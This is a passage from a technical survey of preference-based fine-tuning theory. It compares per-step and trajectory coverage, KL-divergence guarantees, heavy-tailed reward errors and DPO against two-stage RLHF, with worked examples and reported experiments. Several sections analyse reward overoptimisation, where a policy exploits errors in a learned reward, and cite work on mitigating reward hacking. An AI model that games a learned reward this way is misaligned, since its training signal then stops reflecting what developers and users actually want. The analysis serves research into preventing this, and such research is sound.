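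When the data include a reward for every step, per-step coverage is usually enough, since we can estimate each step's reward separately. But raters usually judge whole trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is then not enough, even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. For any C > 1 and any horizon of at least 2, there are problems with a per-step coefficient of at most C on which every method has expected regret of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), no matter how many comparisons it uses. If C instead bounds the trajectory coefficient, their lower bound shrinks like √((C − 1)/N), where N is the number of comparisons, and their algorithm nearly matches it.

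A two-step example shows how this can happen. Each step offers actions 1 and 2, and the state is again the step number. The data contain only the trajectories (1, 2) and (2, 1), half the time each. Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_sa is 2 for any fixed sequence of actions. Suppose the true reward is one of two functions. The first gives 1/2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 at each step, and the second swaps these values. Both give each trajectory in the data a total of 1/2, so comparisons cannot distinguish them. But (1, 1) has a total reward of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and any method has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of them.

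Jia and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They assume that the data record only the total reward of each trajectory, and fit per-step rewards whose sums match the totals. Up to constants, and with n trajectories, the error in the estimated value of any policy π is then at most

H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. No trajectory coefficient appears. They prove a similar bound for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with the usual exponential dependence on the reward range. Their theorem for DPO also depends on C_sa, but it separately assumes a limit on the log density ratio of every trajectory, so it does not do without trajectory-level conditions altogether.

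Zhan and colleagues allow the trajectories in a pair to come from arbitrary distributions, whereas Jia and colleagues assume that a single Markov policy produces all of them. Under a Markov policy, each action depends only on the current state. In the two-step example, when the state is only the step number, such a policy chooses its second action independently of its first. If it takes each action half the time, it also produces (1, 1) and (2, 2), and comparisons with these trajectories distinguish the two rewards.

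Jia and colleagues' proof uses the same recombination to bound the total error under π when errors in the per-step rewards cancel within trajectories in the data. Under a Markov policy, what happens after a given state does not depend on what happened before it, so each beginning that leads to a frequently visited state occurs with each ending that follows it. If the error varied much between beginnings, some of these combinations would have a large total error, and the learned reward would fit the totals poorly. Both the error accumulated before a frequently visited state and the error after it are therefore nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and π visits them at most C_sa times as often as the data policy does. Along trajectories that avoid these states, the errors at successive steps add up to a small total.

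Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also assume a Markov policy. When per-step rewards are between 0 and 1 and the data include one noisy total reward per trajectory, their algorithm's regret is of order H²·√(C_sa/n), where C_sa is the comparator's coefficient. No algorithm can improve on the factor H²/√n by more than logarithmic terms. Ren and Xie extend the guarantee to comparisons, with additional constants from the preference model.

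This result depends on the total reward being a sum of per-step rewards. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that any method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C_sa is constant and the transitions are deterministic. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. For learners that collect their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise shows an exponential gap between outcome feedback and per-step feedback.

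For language models, the improvement from C_traj to C_sa largely disappears. The state is all the text so far, so the last state and action together contain the entire response, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that per-step coverage then essentially amounts to trajectory coverage. One could define a coarser state, such as the list of results a proof has established so far. The true reward of each step and the data-writing policy's probability of taking it would then have to depend only on the coarser state and the step itself. The condition on the policy is doubtful, because a language model's next step can depend on the exact wording of everything before it. Treating the response as one action therefore loses little, and the ratios for whole responses remain the relevant ones unless one makes these assumptions.

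Raters could also compare individual actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that raters judge each action by the reward it would lead to if every later choice were optimal. The data then need to cover the optimal policy's states and actions, and the alternative actions in those states, rather than its trajectories. The exponential factor depends on the largest difference a single action can make, which may be much smaller than the range of total rewards. But raters would have to judge an unfinished piece of work by its best possible continuation, which seems much harder than judging a finished one.

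The table lists the six coefficients. For the multi-step coefficients, "the data" means trajectories from the policy that collected them.

| Coefficient | Definition | What it ignores | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, C∞^π | Largest value of π/π_ref over prompts and responses | How often π gives the worst-covered response; any link between the rewards of different responses | π gives a response that π_ref never gives |
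| Average, C^π | Average of π/π_ref under π | Any link between the rewards of different responses | π gives a response that π_ref never gives |
| Feature-based, C_lin | √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the average feature difference from the baseline relative to the differences within compared pairs | Departures of the true reward from linearity; errors that cancel across π's responses | The average feature difference has a component in a direction in which no compared pair differs |
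| Class-relative, C_r | Largest ratio, over candidate rewards, of the undervaluation of π against the baseline to the root-mean-square error on compared pairs | True rewards outside the class; overvaluation of π | A candidate matches the true reward on all compared pairs but undervalues π against the baseline |
| Per-step, C_sa | Largest ratio, at any step, of how often π and the data reach a state and take an action there | Which steps occur together in a trajectory | π takes an action in some state where the data never contain it |
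| Trajectory, C_traj | Largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under π to its probability in the data | States and rewards that different trajectories share | π produces a trajectory that the data-collecting policy never produces |

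## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Developers rarely compute C^π. They limit the KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), and the usual argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The learned reward is accurate on average over π_ref's responses.
2. The new policy has a small KL divergence from π_ref.
3. When the KL divergence is small, the reward error is about the same on average under both policies.

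Maximum likelihood can make the learned reward accurate on π_ref's responses, and KL-penalised reinforcement learning limits the policy's divergence from π_ref. The optimal policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as π_ref, whose penalty is zero, so β·KL cannot exceed the gain in learned reward. If learned rewards span a range R, the KL divergence is at most R/β, or 10 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues prove this bound and show that DPO has no equivalent. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so a DPO policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still give probability to a response that π_ref never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

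Whether the learned reward's error carries over from π_ref to another policy depends on the size of the KL divergence between them and on how the errors are distributed under π_ref.

### Bounded errors and a very small KL

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality says that it is at most √(KL/2). Suppose that for each prompt the errors e(x,y) lie in an interval of width W. Since e averages zero under π_ref,

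|E_π[e]| ≤ W·√(KL/2).

This bound is W/10 at 0.02 nats and W/2 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats it reaches W, which no policy's average error can exceed anyway. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a limit of 0.02 nats on a 100-token response allows an average of 0.0002 nats per token, and the policy can hardly differ from π_ref.

The bound also doesn't contain ε². Collecting more comparisons makes the learned reward more accurate under π_ref, but it tightens the bound only if it also reduces the largest errors.

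### Errors with light tails

A better bound is available when large errors are rare enough. It comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any function f of the prompt and response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side equals the KL divergence from π to π_ref reweighted in proportion to exp(f), and a KL divergence is never negative.

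Now let f = λe for some positive number λ. The errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing the formula by λ gives

E_π[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2,

and the best choice of λ turns this into

E_π[e] ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

The same bound holds for −e. Mroueh (2024) applies the inequality to the reward instead of its error in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and concludes that no training algorithm can raise a sub-Gaussian reward faster than the square root of the KL divergence. If the reward's tails are between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence.

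When errors are normally distributed, this guarantee is far stronger than the one from coverage. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 under π_ref, and a policy reweights responses exponentially in the error until its KL divergence from π_ref is 10 nats. Its average error is then about 0.45, the maximum the KL bound allows. Its coverage coefficient is e^20, or about 485 million, so the coverage bound √(C^π·ε²) is about 2,200. A KL limit can be informative even when the coverage coefficient is enormous, provided we know something about the tails of the error distribution.

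Mroueh also gives an upper bound on the true reward of a policy trained on a learned reward. The bound is a term that grows like the square root of the KL divergence, minus a penalty for overestimation, which resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. But Mroueh assumes the overestimation instead of deriving it, and an upper bound can't show that the true reward has improved.

### Half the probability on one misjudged response

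The sub-Gaussian bound depends on σ, but reward fitting only makes ε² small. In the earlier example, the learned reward is too high by 1 on one rare response and exact elsewhere, and the policy gives this response half the time. If π_ref gives it with probability q, then ε² is almost exactly q, and the smallest valid σ² is about 1/(2·log(1/q)).

| q (and ε²) | KL, in nats | C^π | Smallest valid σ | Average error under π |
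|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 2.8 | 250 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 10^−4 | 3.9 | 2,500 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 10^−5 | 5.1 | 25,000 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 10^−6 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

From the first row to the last, the in-distribution error falls a thousandfold, while the KL divergence rises by only 3.4 nats and σ falls by less than a third. The average error under π stays at 0.5. The coverage coefficient rises by the same factor by which ε² falls, so the coverage bound √(C^π·ε²) also stays at 0.5, matching the average error.

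The rare response can also stand for all responses that share a flaw raters have hardly ever seen, such as an invented citation. In that case, q is their total probability.

More data do help under a fixed KL limit, but very slowly. If no error is larger than 1, applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to λ|e| with λ = log(1/ε) gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

This step uses exp(λ|e|) ≤ 1 + |e|·(e^λ − 1), which holds for errors of at most 1, and that |e| averages at most ε under π_ref. The guarantee improves with the logarithm of the accuracy, and the rare-response example shows that no bound based on KL and ε² alone can do much better. With a limit of 1 nat, a policy can give the misjudged response with probability 0.22 when ε² is 10^−3, 0.095 when it is 10^−6, and 0.043 when it is 10^−12. If C^π is limited to 10 instead, the coverage bound on the average error is 0.1, 0.003 and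 0.000003 for the same three values of ε².

### KL and the density ratio

The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality bounds the average logarithm of the density ratio w by the logarithm of its average:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log w] ≤ log E_π[w] = log C^π.

A policy with a coverage coefficient of 100 therefore has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from π_ref. Huang and colleagues use the weaker inequality KL ≤ 2·D_χ², which follows because log(1 + z) ≤ z.

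There is no inequality in the other direction, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C^π. Suppose a policy π gives one response probability 0.01, π_ref gives it probability 10^−20, and the other responses have the same relative proportions under both. The KL divergence is 0.4 nats, but C^π is about 10^16.

Song and colleagues make the same point about the largest ratio. A response with probability p under π and q under π_ref adds p·log(p/q) to the divergence, and the other responses can offset at most p of this. A limit of K nats therefore allows a ratio p/q of about exp(K/p). Song and colleagues conclude that a bounded KL divergence cannot by itself guarantee good performance, because the reward error can grow exponentially in moving from π_ref to π. For bounded errors, the danger is somewhat smaller than the formula suggests, because the ratio is largest when p is tiny, and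 a response with tiny p hardly affects the average. The damaging cases have a moderate p, as in the table.

For a policy that optimises the KL-penalised objective, the ratio is exp(r̂/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and the ratio is at most exp(R/β). With R = 1, this limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues show that ratios of this order occur when a rare response has the highest learned reward and nearly all others have the lowest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a bound that depends only on the starting model. No response can have a probability above 1, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any response. This bound is finite for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, but it is extremely large for long responses.

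The example with responses A to D shows the effect of the exponential. The learned reward wrongly assigns 1 to C and correctly assigns 1/2 to A, and π_ref answers C with probability 0.0005. At β = 0.15, the optimal policy is 0.6 nats from π_ref and answers C 2.6% of the time, and its regret against always answering A is 0.03. At β = 0.072, it is 3.5 nats away and answers C half the time, with a regret of 0.25. At β = 0.05, it is 7.1 nats away and answers C 96% of the time, with a regret of 0.48.

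A good choice of β would work here, but cutting β to a third changes the policy from mostly right to mostly wrong. The crossover is at β = 1/(2·log n), where n is the number of comparisons in the construction. It depends on n because n determines how rare C is. A developer who doesn't know which responses the reward model misjudges, or how rare they are, can't know in advance where the crossover is. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which every choice of β does badly.

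These are worst cases, and KL penalties often help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, policies did better without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that reward accuracy correlates with the size of the training gradient. In the paper's experiments, a method that steers training towards small gradients beat a KL penalty. Both results suggest that distance from π_ref is a rough proxy for reward accuracy, and that more direct measures can replace it.

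### Errors with heavy tails

In the examples so far, no error exceeds 1, so a seriously misled policy is at least a moderate distance from π_ref. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a policy may be seriously misled even when its KL divergence from π_ref is arbitrarily small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and study the case where the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, meaning that the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

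The theorem assumes that this distribution has a finite mean and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Under these assumptions, for any target M and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average learned reward above M. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies tends to a value no higher than π_ref's as the limit shrinks to zero. The learned reward can thus rise without bound while the true reward gains nothing. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

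The proof constructs the policy by taking all responses with a learned reward above some threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(reward > t)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the true reward is zero for every response and, under π_ref, the learned reward's error exceeds t with probability t^−3 for every t above 1. The variance of the error is only 0.75. Errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% increases the average learned reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from π_ref of 0.15 nats. Errors above a million have a probability of 10^−18, and a policy that raises this to one in 100,000 achieves the same increase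 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think that, with an ordinary KL penalty, the learned reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let the true reward grow too. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once a policy reaches that cap or target, it can gain more learned reward by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its typical responses. They support this part of their argument with a toy model but don't prove it.

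They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. In the closed form, the weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, which is the same as it would be if the learned reward were perfect.

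#### What measured reward models look like

Which result applies depends on the errors, which can't be observed without the true reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured the tails of the learned reward in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

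The study also included a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, because random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail of the reward distribution. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

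This is reasonable evidence against extreme errors in those two models, but weaker evidence about others, because the search covered a small part of the possible sequences and larger or differently trained reward models may behave differently. A model with a finite vocabulary and context has a bounded reward, so its reward distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical concern is whether the tail is heavy over the range that training can reach.

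Light tails also leave overoptimisation unexplained. If errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is dependence, and they give an example. The true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with a variance of 4 inside it. The learned reward is unbiased at every value of V, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only those have errors. However high a score one selects for, the average true reward never rises above 1. (They state that it tends to zero. Within the range, though, a higher V makes an extreme score easier to reach, so the limit is 1.)

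#### Bounding the reward or changing the divergence

One remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites the heavy-tail result and transforms the reward into a signal between 0 and 1 before training. This removes the failure at vanishing KL, since Pinsker's inequality then applies, but it does not help with the rare misjudged response, whose error was already bounded. Kwa and colleagues add that bounding can distort the goal. A trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

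Another remedy, used in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), is to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, log(E_ref[w^α])/(α − 1). This approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals log C^π at α = 2. The paper proves that, for any α above 1, a limit on this divergence also limits the rise in learned reward if the tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as t^−3. At α = 2, the change-of-measure inequality already covers power laws with a finite variance, because it depends only on C^π and ε². In the example above, a policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a coverage coefficient of about 100,000.

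### Limiting the forward KL instead

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over π_ref's responses, so developers can estimate it from existing data without sampling from the new policy. Song and colleagues note that several methods add the forward KL to DPO.

The forward KL is a weaker safeguard against reward error than the reverse KL. It becomes large when π almost never gives responses that π_ref gives often, but it increases little when π adds probability elsewhere. If a policy follows π_ref with probability 1 − p and otherwise gives a response that π_ref never gives, the reverse KL is infinite, while the forward KL is only log(1/(1 − p)), or 0.69 nats for p = 0.5.

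The forward KL can also be infinite for a policy that the data cover well. In the four-response example, the policy that always answers A has a coverage coefficient of 2 and a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because it never gives the other three responses, but that doesn't make the learned reward for A less accurate.

Pinsker's inequality holds for the forward KL too, because total variation is symmetric. The Donsker–Varadhan bound becomes much less useful. Mroueh shows that the forward version requires sub-Gaussian tails under the new policy instead of under π_ref. To apply it to reward errors, we would need to know how the errors are distributed on the new policy's responses, which is what we wanted to learn from the guarantee.

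A small ε² does not keep the forward KL small either. In an example from Song and colleagues, with their free parameter set to 10, π_ref gives one response probability 0.0001 and DPO's implicit reward for it is too high by 10, so the mean squared error is 0.01. If the true reward is zero everywhere and β = 0.1, the policy gives this response almost exclusively, and the forward KL is about 91 nats. The reverse KL is only 9.2 nats, because concentrating on a response of probability 0.0001 can raise it to at most the logarithm of 10,000.

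## Covering every policy, nearby policies or one policy

Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so a theorem about a training method has to assume that π_ref covers some set of policies. The set may contain every policy, only those within some KL divergence of π_ref, or only the comparator policy.

The strongest assumption, which Song and colleagues call global coverage, caps the uniform coverage coefficient of every policy at a constant C_glo. Some policies always give the same response, so the cap holds only if π_ref gives every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so C_glo must be at least that large for responses of that length. The assumption is milder if it applies only to the policies that training could return. DPO and methods that maximise r̂ without a penalty need this kind of coverage.

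Local coverage applies such a cap only to policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref, so it suits methods that can keep their policy within that limit. Song and colleagues credit the condition to a 2024 paper by Chang and colleagues.

Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the comparator policy. A method that needs only this condition learns a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues point out that the learned policy is also never much worse than π_ref, since π_ref covers itself perfectly. Methods usually achieve this through pessimism, which means valuing poorly covered policies at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

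### A DPO policy that fits the data and leaves them

DPO's need for global coverage follows from an example with no prompt and three responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Let π* be the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let Z* be its normalising constant. Song and colleagues take π*, multiply its probabilities for y₁ and y₂ by e^(−ε/β), and move the remainder to y₃. The implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z* is then too low by exactly ε on both covered responses, so its mean squared error under π_ref is ε². (Their proof has the sign of the Z* term reversed, but the argument works with the correct sign.)

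The table shows the result for β = 1, ε = 0.1, and a reference policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equally often.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | π* | DPO policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| y₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.1 |
| y₃ | 0 | Unknown | 0 | 0.095 | Infinite |

The policy sometimes gives y₃, so its KL divergence from π_ref is infinite. Song and colleagues measure performance by the penalised objective J(π) = E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), which is minus infinity for this policy.

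That score overstates the harm to the true reward. If y₃ has a true reward of 0, the average true reward falls only from 0.73 to 0.66. The probability of y₃ is 1 − e^(−ε/β), which approaches zero as the fit improves but is 63% when ε and β are both 0.1.

But the example also fixes the prompt-dependent shift in the reward, which comparisons cannot determine. If the shift is left free, any policy that gives y₁ and y₂ in the right proportion to each other has zero error, even if it gives y₃ 99% of the time. Song and colleagues use this freedom in a similar counterexample for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that fits differences in log probability ratios by least squares.

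Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO would return the policy in Song and colleagues' example. If the class contains every policy, however, that policy minimises the DPO loss exactly, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, and this ratio is the same as under π*. Many other policies, including π* itself, have the same ratio and therefore the same loss. The doubt is reasonable as a question about training, since the starting point, the network and the optimiser determine which of these policies training reaches.

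One can also exclude the example by definition, as Huang and colleagues do by setting the DPO objective to minus infinity for any policy that gives responses π_ref never gives. A language model gives every response a positive probability, which formally rules out the example too. If π_ref gave y₃ with probability 10^−20, the policy in the table would have a KL divergence of about 4 nats. But no real dataset would contain y₃, so the loss on the data would still not penalize the policy for giving it. The example with responses A to D shows that DPO can fail even when π_ref gives every response a positive probability.

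### Sufficient coverage for DPO and for two-stage RLHF

Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO, provided that its implicit reward r̂ is accurate under π_ref. The first step of the proof removes the KL penalties. For any policy π′, the penalised objective under DPO's own implicit reward equals −β·KL(π′‖π_DPO), plus a constant. It is largest when π′ = π_DPO, so the DPO policy is optimal for its own reward, and

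J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] − E_π_DPO[r* − r̂].

The right-hand side contains only reward errors, which the density ratios relate to the errors under π_ref. Song and colleagues conclude that the gap in J is at most a constant times C_glo·ε. They add that the common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent relies on the much stronger assumption that the implicit reward is correct for every response, not just on average.

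Their theorem for two-stage RLHF assumes that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. The previous section's bound then keeps the KL-penalised policy within 2R′/β nats of π_ref. Let C_loc be the largest density ratio among all policies within that divergence. The gap in J is at most a constant times C_loc·ε. (The proof also needs π* to lie within that divergence, which holds if the true reward satisfies the same bound.)

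C_loc never exceeds C_glo. With finitely many responses, C_loc is finite even when π_ref assigns some of them zero probability, which makes C_glo infinite. But when both are finite, they can be close. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. If the rarest response has probability 10^−470 under π_ref, a policy within 20 nats of π_ref can assign it probability 0.019. C_loc is then only about fifty times smaller than C_glo, and no realistic ε could make the bound useful.

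The earlier limit on the KL-penalised policy's density ratio, here exp(2R′/β), gives a better bound because it doesn't depend on how rare the rarest response is. It also holds for π* if the true reward lies in the same range. The proof only needs to cover these two policies, so exp(2R′/β) can replace C_loc. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 this is about 485 million, far below 10^468, but it still grows exponentially in 1/β. Huang and colleagues list both KL-penalised reinforcement learning and DPO among the methods that need all-policy coverage, citing a 2023 result for policies that are linear in known features. This fits Song and colleagues' theorem, since the local guarantee is weak whenever β is small.

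#### What the bounded reward contributes

The protection comes from combining a bounded reward with a KL penalty that the developers measure on the policy's own samples. In the earlier example, π_ref gives y₃ with probability 10^−20. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, KL-penalised training can multiply that probability by at most 485 million, so it stays below 10^−11 whatever reward y₃ gets. A policy trained with DPO can give y₃ 10% of the time without changing its loss on the data.

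The measurement matters because DPO evaluates log(π/π_ref) only on responses in the dataset. If a policy produces y₃ 10% of the time, a batch of 64 fresh samples will almost certainly include it, and the penalty on y₃ will be large.

Without a bound on the reward, the penalty may not keep the policy close to π_ref. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage RLHF also fails in their three-response example if the learned reward for y₃ grows without limit. When π_ref gives y₃ with probability 10^−20 and the other responses have a reward of 0, a reward of only 4.6 makes the optimal policy at β = 0.1 give y₃ about half the time. They consider unlimited rewards unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. This is a fair description of practice, but it means the theorem's advantage for RLHF depends partly on clipping or normalisation. Bounding DPO's implicit reward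 would require bounding π/π_ref for every policy in the class, and Song and colleagues see no natural class of language models that satisfies such a bound.

The theorem also assumes exact optimisation, but in practice reinforcement learning only approximates the optimal policy. Song and colleagues list ignoring optimisation as a limitation of their work.

#### Whether covering the comparator would be enough

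Two-stage RLHF may need less than local coverage. Song and colleagues leave this open, but they conjecture that covering only the comparator is not enough, because a KL limit permits exponentially large density ratios.

Huang and colleagues' examples support the conjecture. In the example with responses A to D, π_ref covers the comparator well, yet the KL-penalised policy does badly when β is small. In their more elaborate construction, it does badly for every β. They state these results for DPO, but the results also hold for exact two-stage RLHF when each policy in the class is the KL-penalised optimum for some candidate reward, because the two methods then return the same policy.

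### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

One remedy is to limit the KL divergence of DPO's policy directly. Song and colleagues prove that if every policy whose divergence exceeds 2R′/β is discarded before fitting, DPO has the same local-coverage guarantee as two-stage RLHF. Filtering a neural network's policies this way is infeasible, so their practical method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a penalty λ·KL(π‖π_ref) to the DPO loss. Each training step uses a batch of labelled comparisons for the DPO loss and fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy for the penalty.

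They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The base models were Pythia language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries for 600 posts. Each figure below is the mean over three random seeds, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
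| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The drop in KL divergence is clear for both models. The gain in win rate is fairly convincing for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than two standard deviations, with only three runs. HyPO also stayed closer to π_ref when training continued for five epochs (passes through the data).

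These results agree with the theory's prediction that sampling from the policy helps control its divergence. They are weaker evidence that better coverage caused the higher win rates. Both methods used β = 0.05, and the paper does not report whether DPO with a larger β would have closed the gap. Even HyPO's smallest divergence, 27 nats, implies a coverage coefficient of at least e^27, or about 500 billion, so the coverage bounds guarantee nothing useful for any of these policies.

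Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO had an additional length penalty in this experiment, which may account for part of its advantage over DPO. HyPO took 18 hours and DPO took 3.

On the summarisation task, HyPO's win rate was still lower than that achieved in earlier work by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Their coverage theorems do not account for this possible advantage.

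### When the policy class cannot express the reward

The guarantee for DPO under global coverage assumes that DPO's implicit reward has a small error under π_ref. More data makes this error small only if some policy in the class expresses the true reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its policies express only a small fraction of all reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues study what DPO does when no policy in the class expresses the true reward.

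With unlimited data, they show, DPO selects the expressible reward r that minimises

Σ n(y,y′) · KL(P*(y ≻ y′) ‖ P_r(y ≻ y′)),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, n(y,y′) is the number of times raters compared a pair, and P* and P_r are the preference probabilities under the true reward and under r. If r* is expressible, it makes every term zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise no candidate can match every pair, and the counts decide which pairs DPO matches best.

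Their example again has no prompt and three responses, but now π_ref gives each one probability 1/3, so C_glo is only 3. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to an additive constant, so raising the reward of y₁ always lowers that of y₂ by the same amount. The table gives the outcomes at β = 1.

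| Training | θ | y₁ (worth 1) | y₂ (worth 2) | y₃ (worth 0) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between y₁ and y₃ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

When comparisons between y₁ and y₃ dominate, DPO correctly learns that y₁ beats y₃ by 1. It can fit this difference only by lowering the reward of y₂, the best response, and the resulting policy is worse than π_ref. If comparisons between y₂ and y₃ dominated instead, θ would approach −2. Reinforcement learning on an accurate, separately fitted reward avoids this problem because the restriction on the policy doesn't apply to the reward model. The policy it produces cannot have a lower average true reward than π_ref,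 since keeping π_ref incurs no penalty.

The example shows that global coverage is not enough without realisability. It does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, because the in-distribution error never becomes small. That error is 2 in the skewed case and 0.5 in the balanced case, and more comparisons in the same proportions would not reduce it.

The skewed counts also depart from the standard setup, in which both responses are drawn independently from π_ref. If π_ref were uniform, such draws would produce all pairs equally often, and DPO would improve on π_ref. But if π_ref is uneven, independent draws also produce uneven counts. Suppose π_ref gives the three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the policy reweights them by the same three factors. DPO then sets θ to about 0.69, which lowers the probability of the best response from 2% to 0.7%. The average reward still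 rises, from 0.53 to 0.67, because probability moves from y₃ to y₁. So DPO can get the ordering wrong under ordinary sampling, although the average reward need not fall.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward so that the reward can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy. They report that AuxDPO matches held-out human preferences better than DPO.

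### When preferences do not come from a reward

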